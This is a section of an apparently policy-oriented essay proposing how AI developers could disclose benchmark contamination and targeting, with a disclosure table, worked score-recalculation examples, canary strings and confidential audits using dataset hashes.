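### A fuller disclosure

To reveal targeting as well as contamination, a developer would have to report how it prepared for each benchmark whose score it advertises. The table lists what this disclosure could include.

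| What to publish for each benchmark | Cost to the developer | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Practice splits and reworded test questions used in training | Low, since rivals can download the same questions | Memory probes can find some test questions; an audit of the data can find more |
| Number and source of training tasks made or bought to resemble the benchmark | High, since rivals learn what to build | An auditor reads orders and instructions to vendors |
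| Decontamination method and number of matches | Staff and computing time | An auditor plants known copies and counts how many the search finds |
| Score without the matched questions | Low once the search is done, apart from a possibly worse score | Recalculate it from the results for each question |
| Number of versions tested, with their scores | Low, apart from embarrassment | Compare with the records of the leaderboard or evaluator |
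| Any payment for the test or access to its questions | None, unless a contract forbids disclosure | Ask the benchmark's owner |

The second item matters most for detecting targeting, but it is the hardest to define because every programming task resembles SWE-bench Pro to some extent. One workable rule would be based on how the developer created the tasks. The developer would report tasks under a benchmark's name if its instructions to staff or vendors mentioned the benchmark, if it supplied benchmark questions as examples, or if it kept the tasks because they raised scores on it. As a precedent, the transparency index already includes a question about the instructions developers give to people who write training data.

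The rule would miss some targeting. If Sutskever is right that teams take inspiration from evaluations when they decide what to build, they may do so without writing down a benchmark's name. The last condition could also cover too much, since developers choose whole pretraining mixtures partly by benchmark results. For those mixtures, a sentence naming the benchmarks used would be more practical than a count of documents.

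xAI's argument about trade secrets has some force here. A rival that reads "250,000 tasks modelled on SWE-bench Pro" learns that another company thought the work worthwhile. It still has to build the tasks, though, so publishing the number gives away much less than publishing the data. A bigger deterrent may be that the first company to disclose such a figure will look worse than competitors that have done the same thing and said nothing. Leaderboards could reduce this problem by requiring the same disclosure from every entrant.

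Scores without the matched questions are easy to calculate. If a model answers C of N questions correctly, and the search finds M matches of which the model answers K correctly, the score on the rest is

(C − K) / (N − M).

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the developer finds 80 of the questions in its training data. If the model got 78 of those right, its score on the other 920 is 822/920, or 89.3%, slightly below the original 90%. Memorising the matched questions could have directly added at most 7.8 points to the original score, because those 78 correct answers are 7.8% of the full test. The true figure is probably much lower, because the model would have solved many of them anyway.

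The calculation's accuracy depends on how well the search finds copied questions. An auditor could test the search by adding 200 known copies of benchmark questions to a sample of the training data, 50 of them exact and 150 reworded or translated. If the search finds all 50 exact copies but only 15 of the others, it misses nine in ten reworded or translated copies. A developer's report of no matches would then be weak evidence that the training data contains no such copies.

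### Canary strings and confidential audits

Canary strings offer an easier check that doesn't require access to the training data. If a model can reproduce a benchmark's canary string, the string was almost certainly in its training data, because a string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values.

A model that reproduces a canary string may not have seen the benchmark questions, since Zhang and colleagues note that the string can also appear on pages that merely discuss it. Failure to reproduce the string is even weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions, because many copies of them lack the string and a developer that wanted to cheat could delete it. Canary strings are therefore mainly useful for helping careful developers avoid training on the questions by accident, though they occasionally expose a developer that didn't take this care.

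None of this would reveal the hypothetical developer's practice tasks, which contain no benchmark files. Confirming a report about those tasks requires access to the company's records, which a confidential audit could provide without making the records public. The auditor would search the final training data, read a sample of vendor contracts and instructions, and inspect the logs of internal tests. The auditor would then publish only whether the developer's statement about each benchmark was accurate. In the transparency index, IBM earned the point for giving a third party direct access to its training data, so at least one company has found such access acceptable.

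The auditor would not need to read everything. If 5% of a company's many data orders named a benchmark, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A single order for 50,000 tasks among hundreds would be much easier to miss, so the auditor should also examine all the largest orders.

The developer could still hide a dataset by leaving it out of what it shows the auditor. One safeguard is to record a cryptographic hash of each dataset when training begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. The developer could give the auditor the hashes without revealing the data, and the auditor could later use them to check that the files hadn't changed. This would expose later changes, but not a dataset that the developer never recorded. To look for unrecorded datasets, the auditor could compare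 the recorded ones with payments to vendors and with the training system's logs of the files it read.
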